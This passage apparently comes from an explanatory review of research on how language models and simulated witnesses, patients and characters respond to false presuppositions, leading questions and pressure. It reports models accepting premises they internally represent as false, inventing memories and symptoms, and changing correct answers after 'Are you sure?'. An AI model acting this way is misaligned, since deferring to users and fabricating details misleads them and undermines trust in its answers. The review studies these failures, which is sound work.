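The CREPE dataset (Yu et al., 2023) contains questions asked by Reddit users, about a quarter of which rest on a false presupposition. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) used it to test five models on 500 questions with sound premises and 500 with false ones. The models answered both kinds equally fluently. When asked directly whether a question's premise was sound, four of them scored between 0.64 and 0.67 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The fifth, a small model that accepted nearly every premise, scored 0.43.

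*Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) reports that weak checking of presuppositions makes a model worse at answering questions in general. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) cites earlier work on health questions in which models were more likely to agree with false claims when the user presupposed them more strongly.

The two German studies by Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß examined when models reject a question's premise. Both used the same three models, all from 2024, and had people classify every answer as accepting the premise, rejecting it, or being too imprecise to tell.

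For the first study, Lachenmaier and colleagues reversed policy positions that four German parties had confirmed for an official voting guide. For example, they asked whether voters resented the fact that the far-right AfD opposed permanent border controls, which it actually supports. Llama answered that many voters had been angry about it. For the second, Sieker and colleagues invented events in which a politician took part in a rival party's conference. They varied the wording that took the event for granted, the sentence form and how likely the event was.

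| Model | Reversed party positions: accepted | Rejected | Invented conference events: accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41.4% | 38.1% | 10.0% | 84.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 31.3% | 20.7% | 50.0% | 15.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.1% | 10.4% | 91.5% | 2.4% |

GPT-4o rejected most of the invented events but well under half of the reversed positions. Plausibility probably explains much of the difference. GPT-4o accepted 18.1% of invented events that were ordinary for a party conference, such as a speech, but only 1.9% of odd ones, such as karaoke. Acceptance barely changed whether the question was plain, negated or included "possibly". Burnout is plausible in a nurse who left her job, so a question that presupposes it is much more like the one about a speech than the one about karaoke.

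Lachenmaier and colleagues also checked whether the models knew the facts, by asking about each position directly. GPT-4o answered 76.5% of these direct questions correctly, so ignorance can't account for all of its failures. For each position, they asked one question whose correct answer was "yes" and one whose correct answer was "no", three times each. Knowledge helped, but it didn't make GPT-4o object consistently. Where GPT-4o got all six direct answers right, it rejected the false premise on all three attempts for 52.7% of the loaded questions. Where it got at most one right, it accepted the premise on all three attempts for 85.4%.

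One proposed explanation is that models may have picked up the human habit of saving face, which makes people reluctant to contradict each other. The supporting evidence is that GPT-4o got 89.5% of the direct questions right when the correct answer was "yes" but only 63.6% when it was "no". Simple acquiescence would produce the same pattern, and the experiment can't separate the two. Acquiescence also can't fully explain the answers to the loaded questions, because even a plain "no" to whether voters resented the AfD's position accepts the question's false account of that position.

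*Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026), the most recent of these studies, looks at professional questions. It gave nine open-weight models a fixed set of facts and varied the question. In one case, a person wants to sue a national chain whose local branch has closed and asks whom to name in the claim. Lawyers classed this as a question about courts. A misleading version asks whether it is a consumer question, and another adds "given the user's dissatisfaction with a store that closed permanently".

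With multiple-choice answers, the models averaged 55–62% accuracy on neutral questions, 70–90% when the wording favoured the right answer and 48–62% when it favoured a wrong one. Larger models were more accurate when the wording was misleading. When the question simply named a wrong category, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 was right 34% of the time and the 70-billion version 61%.

*Framing QA* also has a harsher score, which counts a case as correct only if the model answers every version of the question correctly. All nine models scored zero on yes/no questions. This is unsurprising, because each case had more than fifty yes/no versions and the models answered only 52–61% of individual questions correctly, which made getting every version right nearly impossible. The models also had to answer at once, without reasoning first, and the tests included no closed models such as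 Claude or GPT.

Most items in *Framing QA* suggest an answer without presupposing it. A model can say "no" to "Is this a consumer question?" without accepting anything, so Kim, Bean and colleagues' description of the effect as reasoning from a false presupposition doesn't quite fit. The items closer to a presupposition attach a misleading reason to the question without naming a wrong answer. Every model scored at least 67% on these, above the range for neutral items. A misleading reason is unlikely to improve accuracy, so these items probably differed from the neutral ones in some other way. *Framing QA* is therefore good evidence that a suggested answer influences models' answers, but much weaker evidence about what models take for granted.

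### One witness, five kinds of question

None of those models was simulating a person. In *Reading Between The Lines*, Vetticaden, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested simulated witnesses they had built to train lawyers for depositions, where lawyers question a witness under oath before trial. They based 300 simulations on transcripts from litigation over opioid sales. Each witness has a personality type and six scores, such as composure and agreeableness, which the program updates after each question and passes to the language model.

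Each witness first answered up to ten questions from the original transcript. Five identical copies of that witness then answered one question each, so that the question forms could be compared fairly. All the witnesses in this test had the "cooperative" personality. Another language model judged the answers for hedging and for whether the witness accepted the lawyer's framing.

| Form | Question | Average words | Answers with hedging | Framing fully accepted |
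|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | "Can you walk me through what you knew about [topic]?" | 175.9 | 96.3% | Not scored |
| Clarifying | "When you say you were 'generally aware' of [topic], what specific information…?" | 148.8 | 92.7% | Not scored |
| Closed | "You were aware of [topic], correct?" | 86.5 | 81.3% | Not scored |
| Leading | "Would you agree that [fact]?" | 78.8 | 86.7% | 142 of 300 |
| High-pressure | "Isn't it true you knew that [fact]?" | 68.4 | 82.3% | 88 of 300 |

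The answer lengths are the most reliable result, since a program can count words. Open questions drew answers more than twice as long as leading ones. But the simulation was partly designed to produce this difference, because a leading question lowers the witness's talkativeness score before the model answers. The experiment shows that the design works, and gives less evidence about how a language model would answer without that score.

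The acceptance figures need more caution because nobody checked these scores against human raters. In a separate test, human raters agreed with the judge's acceptance scores 68.8% of the time, which was too low by the team's own standard to rely on the scores. The suggested facts also came from the case material, so a witness who agreed may have been telling the truth. The high-pressure question adds an accusation, and agreeing that you knew about something is harder than agreeing that it happened, so the lower figure for that question doesn't show that pressure makes witnesses more resistant.

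The cooperative witnesses could refuse an accusation. When a lawyer asked whether they would personally say they had "dropped the ball", 297 of 300 avoided a full admission. But the lawyer put that claim to them directly, and something obvious was at stake.

The clarifying question is closer to the nurse's problem. It assumes the witness has said she was "generally aware" of the topic, but Vetticaden and colleagues used the same wording for every witness, whatever she had said before. A lawyer would call this a clarifying question, but it puts words in the witness's mouth more than the question labelled "leading" does. The judge found no pushback in 199 of the 300 answers and an outright challenge in only 8. Human raters agreed with its pushback scores just 54% of the time, so these counts are rough.

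### False facts put to characters

Two benchmarks from 2024 tested whether role-played characters notice when a user gets facts about their lives wrong. In *Enhancing Role-playing Systems through Aggressive Queries*, Tang, Ou and colleagues (2024) had language models chat with 190 characters and slip false details into friendly conversation. For instance, a user might send greetings to Harry Potter's parents, who died when he was very young. A scoring model rated how well each answer fitted the character on a five-point scale. GPT-4 scored highest, with an average of only 2.33, and the weakest model scored 2.17.

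Those scores combine several things, including personality and values, and not every question was a good trap. Human reviewers of 50 samples found that 80% contained false information and that 74% concealed it. Tang and colleagues also observed that a model could answer accurately if they told it about the trap beforehand. They used this to write training examples for characters that reject false facts.

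Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing and Mitigating the Challenge of Detecting Character Knowledge Errors*, took 495 true facts about nine famous people and fictional characters and made two false versions of each. One contains a mistake the character could correct, and the other mentions something the character could never have heard of.

In the correctable version, the user asks Beethoven whether he remembers his dear friend Karl Amenda, who taught him the violin and viola. Amenda was a real friend, but a relative named Franz Rovantini taught Beethoven both instruments. Llama 3 8B, playing Beethoven, recalled "a most excellent and patient instructor". The false claim is in a relative clause, as "that made you quit" is in the question to the nurse.

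GPT-4o caught 44% of the correctable mistakes and 52% of the impossible ones. The gap was wider for Llama 3 70B, at 33% and 65%. That fits the German results, since a wrong violin teacher is more plausible than modern software in Beethoven's life. Zhang, Nie and colleagues later also tested reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. The improvement was modest, with DeepSeek-R1 catching 44% of the correctable mistakes about events in a character's life, against 39% for GPT-4o.

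A model can correctly deny a claim and still accept what the question presupposes. In one benchmark example, a user asks Martin Luther King Jr. whether he was the son of Guido van Rossum, the creator of the Python programming language. Llama 3 8B replies that he was not the son of Guido van Rossum, the creator of the Python programming language. The denial is correct, but it gives King knowledge of a programming language that appeared more than twenty years after his death. The benchmark counts this as a failure because King should have been baffled by the name.

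### Missing knowledge, or the role?

A simulated Beethoven might accept a question that names the wrong teacher either because the model hasn't learned who taught him, or because it has but is going along with the question as part of the role-play.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, offer a way to tell these apart. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activity to estimate whether the model treats a statement as true or false. Then they had models play 15 characters from the past, including Darwin, and compared false statements the character would have believed, such as that light travels through an invisible "aether", with false statements the character would have rejected.

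A prompt alone made Llama 3.3 70B identify itself as the character every time. But in the model's internal representations, false claims that the character would have believed scored only slightly closer to true than other false claims. Further training on 300 answers in the character's voice moved these claims by only 0.05 on a scale where 0 is a typical false statement and 1 a typical true one. When challenged, the trained characters stood by the claims just 14% of the time. More intensive character training had a larger effect, moving the claims by 0.12 and raising the share that characters stood by to 62%.

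Sturgeon and colleagues didn't test leading questions, and they acknowledge that their probe may partly measure how plausible a statement sounds. But if their result also holds for leading questions, a model can accept Amenda as Beethoven's teacher while representing the claim as false. The observation by Tang and colleagues also suggests this, since a warning about a trap would hardly help a model that had no information about the right answer. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* provides further support, because the models' internal signals separated sound premises from false ones better than anything in their output.

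Knowledge still helps models catch mistakes, but it doesn't solve the problem. When Zhang, Nie and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 relevant passages from a character's Wikipedia article, the share of correctable mistakes it caught rose from 24% to 47%.

None of these character studies put the same loaded question to the same model in and out of character, so it is unknown how much the role itself adds. The role can't be the whole explanation, since the models in the German studies accepted false premises without playing anyone. It plausibly makes a model more likely to accept them, because correcting a user is part of an assistant's job but can mean breaking character in a role-play.

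Unlike with Beethoven and Darwin, the model has no suppressed knowledge about the nurse for a warning or a probe to bring out. It may have read about Beethoven's teachers, but whether this nurse burnt out is in neither its training data nor her profile. The closest comparison is with the party positions on which GPT-4o got only two or three of six direct answers right and was more or less guessing. It accepted the premise on all three attempts for 41% of those questions, its most common result, even though not knowing should have made it more careful.

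## Inventing answers where the record is silent

The nurse's profile doesn't give her reason for leaving, but the model simulating her still has to produce a fluent reply in her voice. The question about burnout already supplies most of the content, so the model only has to add details, which it can draw from the many descriptions of exhausted nurses in its training data.

In *The Situated Identity Test*, He and Yu (2026) illustrate the problem with two invented women named Mara, both 30-year-old software engineers from Montana with the same education, hobbies and personality. One built robots in Seattle and has never been to Asia, while the other worked on cryptography in Zurich and lived in Kyoto for three years. If a model has only the description they share and is asked where Mara found the best matcha during her time in Kyoto, He and Yu expect it to describe a charming tea shop. The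 memory would be false for the first Mara even if everything the model said about Kyoto were accurate.

They also prove a limit on how accurate any model can be here. Suppose *m* different lives fit the same profile, and no answer to a question is right for more than one of them. A model that works from the profile alone will then be right at most 1/*m* of the time, averaged over the lives. This is because the model receives the same input whichever life is the real one, so it gives each possible answer with the same probability in every case. Since each answer is right for at most one life, the model's chances of being right for each of the *m* lives add up to no more than 1.

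A more capable model can't overcome this limit, because the missing information isn't in its input. If the aim is to stay faithful to the record, the model can avoid the problem by abstaining. "I haven't said whether I lived in Japan" is a faithful answer for both Maras.

### Why silence is not a "no" either

A designer can guard against invented memories by telling the model to deny whatever the record leaves out, but this works only where the record is complete. In He and Yu's approach, the designer declares topic by topic where that is so. If a record is declared to list every pet a person had in 2021, and it lists no dog, the person had no dog that year. The nurse's record might be complete for her employment dates, but it is not complete for her reasons and feelings.

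Silence can still be evidence, and its strength depends on how likely the record was to mention the matter. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of nurses who leave early have burnt out, and that a short profile would mention burnout in 20% of those cases. If the profile doesn't mention it, the probability that the nurse had burnt out falls only from 30% to about 26%. If the record is instead a long interview, where burnout would have come up in 90% of those cases, silence lowers the probability to about 4%. "I wasn't burnt out" would be a fairly safe guess from the interview, but from the profile it would be wrong about a quarter of the time, and the user couldn't tell that it was a guess.

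### Told to improvise, or told to hold back

Two tests of AI doctors show how much a simulated patient's answers depend on the designer's instructions. The patient in *ClinDEF* receives a description of an illness that it "firmly believes" it has. If its information doesn't fully match the doctor's question, it must improvise from the question and its assumed condition. It must also label every answer positive or negative, with no label for "I don't know". Elsewhere in the paper, the designers describe the patient's replies as strictly constrained by the case profile, which is hard to reconcile with an instruction to improvise.

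One of the *ClinDEF* profiles describes a 35-year-old woman with a disorder of the pituitary gland and "intermittent headaches", but doesn't specify the time of day. Suppose a doctor asks her, "They're worst in the mornings, aren't they?" The model has to choose positive or negative, and its best guide is whether morning headaches fit the illness. The simulated patient would therefore tend to confirm the symptom if the doctor has guessed the illness correctly and deny it if not, though the case contains neither answer.

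This kind of invention is hard to catch by checking realism. Five clinicians reviewed 200 *ClinDEF* cases and, by majority vote, judged 93.5% coherent and realistic. But they were checking whether the answers fitted the disease, so an invented symptom would pass if it was typical.

*DIPSY* makes invention harder by splitting each reply into two steps. First, the model picks the one item in the patient's profile that the question is about, or returns "None". Then it writes the reply using only that item, the conversation so far and basic details about the patient. If the first step returned "None", the patient may say it isn't sure or hasn't noticed the symptom, ask what the doctor means, or say only what it does know. The prompt also forbids the patient to confirm any specific detail the doctor names unless the selected item contains it. If the item mentions headaches but not when they occur,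 a patient asked about morning headaches should talk about the headaches without confirming that they happen in the morning.

That is a much better defence against a direct suggestion, but the prompt only tells the patient to answer about what it was given "instead", not to correct the doctor. If the doctor asks, "How has the burnout affected your sleep?" and the profile includes insomnia, the patient can follow the instruction by describing its sleepless nights, without confirming or correcting the doctor's assumption about burnout.

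"I haven't noticed that" denies a symptom, while "I'm not sure" leaves the question open, and the experts who rated the *DIPSY* patients disagreed about whether denials were faithful to the profile. Three clinical psychologists scored 46 conversations for fidelity. Two gave averages of 4.87 and 4.75 out of 5, while the third gave 3.93 because they counted denying a symptom that the profile didn't list as a violation. The designers kept the denials. Their profiles contain everything needed for the diagnosis, so they treat unlisted symptoms as absent, and denying one can rule out other illnesses but never the right one.

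Neither team tried the other's instruction on its own patients, so the comparison rests more on the wording of the prompts than on results. The *DIPSY* team had Claude Sonnet 5 rate 2,068 conversations, counting it as a violation if the patient confirmed an unlisted symptom or detail. The average fidelity score was 4.81 out of 5. However, the questions came from AI doctors told to ask about one thing at a time, and users with a theory to confirm are likely to push harder. There may also be a trade-off between realism and fidelity. Patients played by Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than those played by GPT 5.6 Terra on realism (4.89 against 4.67) and lower on fidelity (4.73 against 4.89).

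### Patients with every symptom

*The Average Patient* gives the best measurements of what models do when the record is nearly empty. It compares 17 models with eight samples of real people on questionnaires about depression, anxiety, trauma and other conditions. In the main test, the whole record is one line, such as "You are a person living with moderately severe depression." The model must answer questions about sleep, appetite, concentration and other details that the record doesn't cover.

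The main questionnaire, the PHQ-9, lists nine symptoms of depression. Respondents rate how often each has bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), for a total between 0 and 27. One person can reach a total of 18 by having six symptoms nearly every day and none of the other three, and another by having all nine on more than half the days. The researchers therefore compared each simulated patient with real people who had exactly the same total, so that any remaining difference would be in which symptoms people have rather than how ill they are overall.

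| Questionnaire and measure | Simulated patients | Real people with the same totals |
|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 (depression): answers of "not at all" | 0–4.5% | 10–15% |
| PHQ-9: forms reporting all of the first eight symptoms | 99.1–100% | 47–60% |
| GAD-7 (anxiety): forms reporting all seven symptoms | 99–100% | 47–62% |

The PHQ-9 figures cover totals from 15 to 24, and the ranges show the spread across the 17 models. The second row leaves out the ninth item, which asks about thoughts of being better off dead or of self-harm. In a related test of seven models, between 84% and 100% of simulated patients with these totals reported such thoughts, compared with 42% of real people.

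Adding more biography didn't help much, and even a long record can leave out what a question asks about. When the researchers added a name, age, occupation and source of stress, the simulated patients still almost never answered "not at all". Using 400 detailed intake forms from a published counselling simulator didn't help much either.

The same thing happened in conversation. Seven models simulated patients in clinical interviews that used neutral questions, such as "How has your energy been during the day?" When the models were given only the severity of the patient's depression, the patient appeared to have all eight symptoms in at least 97.5% of interviews. So a simulated patient can invent symptoms without being asked a leading question. A leading question about almost any common symptom of depression will get a "yes", but the patient would probably have reported the symptom in response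 to a neutral question too.

Another part of the study suggests that the gaps in the record are largely responsible. The researchers gave five of the models a real person's answers to all nine items as private background. The interviews then conveyed every symptom the person had, and about 85% of the symptoms the person didn't have came across as absent. The other 15% came across as present even though the background ruled them out. Some of these may be errors by the AI rater, since human raters found that 89% correctly came across as absent in a smaller set of transcripts.

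### People who invent symptoms do it differently

A model playing a patient from a one-line description has to invent most of its answers, as does a healthy person faking an illness. *The Average Patient* compares the model with such people using an existing study of university students. In that study, 69 students had been injured, 46 were uninjured and answered honestly, and 39 were uninjured but were told to fake an injury to get money off their tuition. All filled in a questionnaire about 20 symptoms of post-traumatic stress.

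The fakers answered "not at all" 0.90 times as often as injured students with the same totals, a difference small enough to be chance. The 17 models, playing an injured student, did so at most 0.37 times as often. People who make up an illness apparently leave some symptoms out, as real patients do. The group of fakers was small, and many of the models had higher totals than the students. But the gap remained within the fakers' usual range of totals, where the ratio was 0.87 for the fakers and at most 0.43 for any model with enough answers to compare.

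### Typical symptoms, or just "yes"?

These results look a lot like acquiescence. A patient who says "yes" to everything would also report every symptom, and the PHQ-9 has no reverse-keyed items to distinguish acquiescence from other causes. *The Average Patient* offers a different explanation, the "average-patient hypothesis", in which a model gives each item the answer it predicts is typical for the stated condition and severity.

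The hypothesis has a precise form. Let *K* be the number of items, and let *ε* be the highest probability, on any item, that the model departs from its typical answer. If the typical answer to every item is at least "several days", then

*P*(all *K* symptoms reported) ≥ 1 − *Kε*

With nine items and a 2% chance of departing from the expected answer on each, at least 82% of forms will report all nine symptoms. Under the same hypothesis, if models answer 1 to every item for mild depression, 2 for moderate and 3 for severe, the totals should be near 9, 18 and 27. The median totals across models were 12, 17 and 25.

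The main evidence that simulated patients don't answer yes to every question comes from a questionnaire about physical symptoms. They reported fainting 21% of the time, compared with 76% for real people with the same total scores. They also under-reported pain during intercourse and, on another questionnaire, hoarding. A model that always answered yes would have reported these symptoms as often as any others. A tendency to avoid sexual topics might explain the under-reporting of pain during intercourse, but not of fainting or hoarding.

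Twelve published personas offer a further test, because each lists four key symptoms and leaves the others open. The share of unlisted symptoms that models reported varied with the persona's condition, so the models were not just saying "yes". For the three mildest personas, they reported between 7% and 33% of the unlisted symptoms, compared with 27–36% for real people with the same totals. For the other nine, they reported 54–100%, compared with 55–93% for real people. Gabriel, whose depression is mild but not minimal, had 82% of his unlisted symptoms, against 68% in comparable people. The models seem to treat an unlisted symptom as probably absent when the rest of the record describes someone fairly healthy, and as probably present when it describes someone ill.

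Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found that simulated employees preferred the middle of the scale. That preference would also explain why few patients answer "not at all", but not why patients with severe depression have a median total of 25 out of 27.

The average-patient account therefore fits better than yes-saying, but the word "typical" needs qualifying. Three quarters of comparable real people reported fainting, so it was common among them, and the models must be reproducing something closer to a textbook picture of the illness than to the people who have it. The researchers also didn't independently measure what counts as typical for each model, which makes it too easy to call a symptom atypical because the models left it out. A model could also combine a textbook picture with a slight lean towards "yes", which would be difficult to detect in these data.

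For the retired nurse, the stereotype of nurses matters more. Burnout is a familiar reason for leaving nursing, so a model is likely to accept it. If the user had asked how her gambling debts affected her family, the same model might well have rejected the premise, even though it had no more information about her burnout than about her debts.

### A year of memories that nobody had

The most detailed evidence of invented episodes, which are more complex than invented symptoms on a checklist, comes from Renze's *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026), a study of a book about her own life. In 2025 Renze used OpenAI models to draft 366 first-person entries, one for each day of the year, each built around an anecdote from her past. The models received a template, two sample entries with some personal facts, and an inspirational quotation for the day. They did not receive her memoirs or other writing,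 which an AI auditor later used to check each anecdote.

| Auditor's verdict | Days | Closest status of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The sources bear out the scene | 12 | Supported |
| Real people or places, invented scene | 227 | Unspecified |
| Nothing in the sources to connect it to | 108 | Unspecified |
| The sources show it to be false | 19 | Contradicted |

Of the 366 anecdotes, 354 (96.7%) failed verification, but the sources contradicted only 5.2%, so a test that counted only contradictions would have passed nearly 95% of them. Most were plausible and impossible to check. Renze did work at Evernote, a software company, but the 80-hour weeks described in one entry appear nowhere in her records. Other entries describe children she doesn't have, an ocean crossing, and a car crash as an adult.

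Renze then reran 60 of the days with newer models. With the original kind of input, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 both failed on every day. In another run, GPT-5.4 also received relevant excerpts from Renze's own writing, with instructions to use only material the excerpts supported and to say when it didn't know. It still produced an unverifiable anecdote on 50 of the 60 days, a failure rate of 83.3%. That is a real improvement on the same model's 100% without the excerpts, which is a fairer comparison than the 96.7% for the original book.

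The book is about one person, Renze, who also wrote the study. AI models assigned nearly all the verdicts, and Renze ruled on only four points. Two other AI raters each rechecked 60 of the original days and agreed with the pass-or-fail verdicts 95% and 98% of the time. They agreed much less about the type of failure, mainly because the rubric doesn't define when an anecdote counts as having a real setting. Some unverified anecdotes may be true, since nobody writes down everything that happens to them.

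More importantly for simulated people, the models were answering writing prompts, not leading questions. Each entry in the gift book called for a memory, which pushed the models to produce one, and the format didn't allow the short replies that an interview does. The 96.7% figure therefore can't be used to estimate how often a simulated person invents things under questioning. But the daily quotation suggested at most a theme, and the models supplied the events themselves. A leading question makes it easier to invent a memory because it supplies the event as well.

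### Mistaking an invented memory for confirmation

When the simulated nurse says, "It was hard on my husband. I came home with nothing left," she adds two details that weren't in the question. Both come from the model's general knowledge of nurses, marriages and exhaustion. With a human witness, unprompted details like these can be a reason to believe the story, because they may come from memory.

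Her reply therefore tells the user nothing about whether she burnt out. The model has the same profile and the same question whether she did or not, so it is equally likely to describe burnout in both cases. In symbols,

*P*(burnt out | record, reply) = *P*(burnt out | record)

This holds however vivid the reply is, and even if the user asks again and gets the same story, since the model can repeat a story without having any more information. Repetition can mislead, as in Renze's book, where the non-existent children turned up on several different days. The equation doesn't hold for a public figure whose life the training data covers, because the reply may then contain information that the record lacks. Even where the equation holds, the reply may be right by luck or teach the user something about nurses in general.

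Practice interviews carry a similar risk. *The Average Patient* scored an AI interviewer on simulated patients defined only by a stated severity. An interviewer that reported every symptom as present would have scored just as well, because these patients had almost every symptom. On patients built from real people's answers, the AI interviewer got 96–98% of symptoms right, while always answering "present" got 81%. A trainee who practises on patients defined only by severity could assume every symptom is present and never learn that this is a mistake.

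The evidence on how readily users believe an invented memory is indirect. Renze cites an experiment by Chan and colleagues (2024) in which chatbots interviewed human witnesses and amplified their false memories. Someone who interviews the simulated nurse is instead the one asking the questions, and the answers confirm the burnout theory they already had. That could make them easier to convince, because people like to be right, or harder, because they know they are talking to a simulation.

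## Deferring to the questioner and changing answers under pressure

Suppose the simulated nurse answers the burnout question well by saying, "I left in 2019, but I haven't said why." The user may then reply, "Are you sure? You sound exhausted just talking about it." This reply adds nothing to her record, so her answer should stay the same. If she now says she remembers being burnt out, the user's doubt is the most likely reason.

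Interviewers put the same kind of pressure on human witnesses, and forensic psychologists have measured how often people give in to it. They distinguish "yield", which is going along with a leading question when it is first asked, from "shift", which is changing an answer after the interviewer shows disapproval.

### Why witnesses give in

The standard account comes from the psychologists Gudjonsson and Clark. As Gudjonsson, Giostra and Vagni (2026) summarise it in *Differences in Immediate and Delayed Suggestibility Among Children With Dyslexia and Controls*, people accept a suggestion only when they are uncertain of the answer, trust the interviewer, and expect to succeed, which in an interview means feeling that they ought to know the answer. Even then, they may resist by saying "no" or "I don't know", or by explaining what is wrong with the question, as in "that was not mentioned".

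The simulated nurse is in much the same position. The gap in her profile corresponds to the uncertainty, and the model's training to be helpful corresponds to the trust. The role adds the expectation of knowing, because anyone would assume a nurse knows why she left her job. An assistant can easily say that it doesn't know a stranger's reasons, but if the nurse doesn't know her own, the simulation seems to have failed. This comparison doesn't require the model to feel anything.

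*Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) suggests why "Are you sure?" often changes a model's answer, even though the question contains no argument. People rarely ask it when they agree, so it is a sign that the answer was wrong. A model trained to follow users' preferences may then accept a claim, such as the nurse's burnout, simply because it can't refute it.

### The Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale

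Gudjonsson's test exists in two versions with different stories. In the first, a thief robs a woman of her handbag on holiday in Spain. In the second, a couple save a neighbour's boy from a bicycle accident. Hein, Scheuble and colleagues (2021) describe the procedure in *Psychometric Properties of a German Online Version of the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale*:

1. The tester reads the story aloud. The second version has about 180 words and 40 details to remember, according to *Interrogative suggestibility in the elderly*.
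2. The person retells everything they remember, and in the standard procedure does so again about 50 minutes later.
3. The tester asks 20 questions, of which five are neutral and 15 are leading. Ten of the leading questions invite a "yes" to something the story didn't say, and five offer a choice between two wrong answers.
4. However well the person did, the tester tells them that they have made a number of errors and must try to be more accurate.
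5. The tester asks all 20 questions again.

Yield 1 is the number of leading questions the person gives in to in the first round, from 0 to 15, and Yield 2 is the same count for the second round. Shift is the number of answers, including those to neutral questions, that clearly change between rounds, from 0 to 20. Total suggestibility is Yield 1 plus Shift.

Suppose a witness first gives in to four leading questions. After the criticism, she gives in to three more, takes back one of the original four, and changes her answer to one neutral question. Her Yield 1 is 4, her Yield 2 is 6, her Shift is 5 and her total is 9. Shift counts the answer she took back, even though that change was an improvement, so it measures how much the criticism unsettled her rather than how far she moved towards the tester's suggestions.

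The scale counts "no" as resistance. *Evaluating autobiographical skills and their relationship with suggestibility in children* gives a sample question from the second version, "Did the boy's bicycle get damaged when it fell to the ground?" A child who answers "no" has resisted the suggestion that the bicycle was damaged. This scoring suits the scale's purpose but would be too generous to the simulated nurse, because her "no" would be as unsupported as her "yes".

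Scores vary a great deal. In Hein and colleagues' online version, 560 German students averaged only 1.44 on Yield 1 and 1.81 on Shift. They read the story on a screen and faced no interviewer, but the lack of an interviewer may not explain both low scores, because earlier English and Japanese online versions produced less yielding but more shifting than the face-to-face test. Apparently, a written message saying that they have made mistakes is enough to make people change their answers, and chatbot users can also apply pressure only through written messages.

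### Believing it or going along with it

A witness who says "yes" when asked whether something happened may have come to believe it did, or may just want the interview to end. Gudjonsson, Giostra and colleagues (2024), in *The relationship of compliance with immediate and delayed suggestibility*, call the second compliance, which means going along with a proposition or request for some immediate gain, usually to please someone or avoid a confrontation. Unlike a suggestible witness, who accepts the message, a compliant witness can privately reject it.

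A single "yes" doesn't show which of the two happened. Gudjonsson and colleagues gave the scale and a separate compliance questionnaire to 454 Italian schoolchildren aged 10 to 15. Compliance correlated at 0.50 with Yield 1 but only 0.17 with Shift. In the original study of 119 adults, the correlation was lower for Yield 1 (0.40) than for Shift (0.53). These figures don't support a neat division between Yield as a measure of belief and Shift as a measure of social pressure.

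The children also retold the story a week later. On average, they had given in to 7.5 of the 15 leading questions, but their retellings included only 0.7 false details from those questions. Much of what they agreed to may never have entered their memory of the story. But they also recalled only about 11 of the 40 true details, so leaving out a false detail doesn't prove that a child disbelieved it.

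A model that has learned the relevant fact can reasonably be described as going along with the questioner, meaning only that it accepts in one reply what it rejects when asked plainly. This needn't involve a wish to please. In *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025) took cases where models had failed to point out a false presupposition and asked the same models directly whether it was true. The models correctly called it false in 51–75% of these cases, depending on the model. Sturgeon and colleagues' probe of models playing historical characters pointed to the same conclusion.

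This description doesn't fit the nurse, since the model has no hidden answer about her burnout. In her case, it is more useful to ask how far the accepted claim spreads. Later answers in the same conversation can build on it. A new conversation starts from the original profile, without the burnout, unless the developer saves earlier conversations as memories. In that case, a single careless "yes" becomes part of her record, and she will mention the burnout to the next user without being asked.

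### Agreeable characters

If deference causes unsupported agreement, a character's personality should affect how often it happens. Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) tested this in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* with 13 small open-weight models and 275 invented characters, each described in a short paragraph. The characters ranged from a private equity partner who strips factories of their assets to a monk who prays all day for the suffering of the world. Each model filled in a 40-item agreeableness questionnaire about every character, then answered 4,950 messages as that character. In each message, a user gave an opinion and asked for agreement with a phrase such as "Don't you agree?"

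The models had to begin each reply with a fixed phrase. A program then searched the replies for keywords and scored each one 1 for agreeing, 0 for disagreeing, or 0.5 for partially agreeing or disagreeing. The averages below, on a scale from 0 to 100, are for the model with no character and for the more and less agreeable halves of its characters.

| Model | No character | All characters | More agreeable half | Less agreeable half |
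|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36 | 5 | 9 | 1 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 41 | 17 | 20 | 15 |
| Phi-4 Mini | 36 | 14 | 17 | 11 |
| Mistral 7B | 46 | 29 | 33 | 25 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 40 | 32 | 34 | 30 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 39 | 40 | 40 | 41 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 37 | 59 | 57 | 62 |

In nine of the 13 models, the more agreeable a character was, the more it agreed with the user, with correlations from 0.22 to 0.87. But in all nine, even the more agreeable half of the characters agreed with the user less than the plain assistant did. Both effects are clearest in Llama 3.1 8B, where agreeable characters scored about nine times as high as disagreeable ones but only a quarter as high as the model with no character.

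The differences between characters are smaller than the effect sizes suggest. The paper's abstract gives a largest effect size of 2.33, for SmolLM3, but the results table gives 0.46 for that model and a maximum of 1.28, for OLMo 3 7B. The effect size divides the gap between two groups by the spread within them, so a modest gap can produce a large value when scores within each group vary little. OLMo's 1.28 corresponds to scores of 9 and 3 out of 100.

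The scoring is also crude, because a model that partially disagreed with everything would score 50, the same as one that partially agreed with everything. Shah and colleagues say they checked the scoring against human judgements, but the appendix where they promise the results describes only the keyword rules.

Playing a character probably makes a model agree less with users because the character comes with opinions. The private equity partner, for example, has reasons to object when a user attacks the rich. This also makes the agreeableness result harder to interpret, since the monk and the private equity partner differ in their politics and professions as well as in how pleasant they are.

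These were all questions of opinion, and a character's opinions don't help much with facts about the character's life. A model playing a sharp-tongued nurse might well reject the user's view that nurses retire too early. But if the user mentions the nurse's husband, the model can't infer from her personality whether she has one, and it might even accept that she does and have her complain about him.

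### Twins that obeyed less than people

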